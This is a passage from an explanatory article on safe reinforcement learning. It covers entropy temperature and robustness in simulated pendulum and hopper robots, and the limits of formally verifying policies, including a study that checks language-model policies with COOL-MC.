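The entropy bonus also changes which route the agent takes. Next to a cliff, only three of the four moves are safe, so the highest possible entropy there is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, compared with ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the open. At α = 4, each step beside the cliff can therefore lose up to 1.15 of bonus, slightly more than the 1 lost by making an extra move when every move has a reward of −1. In the paper's version of the cliff, the most likely path moves farther from the edge as α rises. If α is too high, an agent that starts on the left heads for the top-left corner and doesn't reach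 the target. A high α can also outweigh a fixed penalty, so the penalty has to rise with α.

Keeping a distance should help if something disturbs the agent's actions. Massiani and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots, training each at ten temperatures with 25 random seeds. In the tests, they always ran the most likely action and added random noise that had been absent during training.

- The pendulum starts upright and gets more reward the closer it leans to 40°, but its motor is too weak to hold that angle. It fails at 90°.
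- The hopper is a one-legged robot that gets reward for moving forward and staying upright. It fails when it loses its upright posture.

The table shows the average share of episodes without a failure. The pendulum's control signal ranges from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1.

| Temperature α | Pendulum, noise up to 1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
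|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

Higher temperatures mostly made the robots much more robust but earned them less reward. The pendulum stayed closer to upright, and the hopper moved more slowly. At high temperatures some hoppers stood still, which is safe and still earns the reward for staying upright.

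In theory, a sufficient penalty makes the most likely action of the *optimal* policy safe, but the trained hoppers still failed on average in up to 11% of episodes without noise. The results varied widely between seeds, which the researchers attribute to training runs that ended in suboptimal solutions. The theorem also doesn't cover continuous states and actions, which the hopper has.

### From small models to large systems

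Exact checks of whole runs are feasible only for small models, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion combinations. Building only the reachable states helps, but in the bridge model it only cut the number from 156,579 to 27,856. The sampled policy in Crazy Climber had 40,960 reachable states, and checking it took 22 minutes.

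Larger systems need different methods. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates checks of single decisions from checks of whole runs. A check of a single decision might prove that a robot with an obstacle ahead never chooses to drive forward, for any sensor reading within a certain distance of a given one. Such a check needs no model of the environment, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Only three of the methods in the survey's table cover more than one step.

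Proofs about single decisions prove the invariant only if together they cover every state the agent can reach and rule out every unsafe action in each of those states. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass a local check at every step and still break a rule later because small errors accumulate.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the COOL-MC method to language models that choose actions in Frozen Lake, a taxi task and a simple stock market. The program describes each state in a prompt and converts the model's answer into an action. The language models generally did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning. They were open models that run on a desktop computer, so this ranking is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

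Two simplifications of the models matter more here. The researchers fixed the random seed so that each prompt always produced the same answer. Deployed language models usually sample their answers, and sampling can make a safe policy unsafe, as in Crazy Climber. The models also saw only the current state. For an agent that remembers its earlier messages, a checker would have to treat each history as a separate state.

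Small models can prove that a failure is possible and show how it arises, but a handful of policies in simple games can't show how common such failures are in large systems.

Small models would also allow a more direct test of the bounds for near-optimal policies. Researchers could train many policies in the same model, stopping training at different distances from the optimum. Storm could then compute each policy's expected reward and violation probability from its Markov chain. Comparing each violation probability with the worst case at the same ε would show whether ordinary training tends to produce policies near that worst case or much safer ones.
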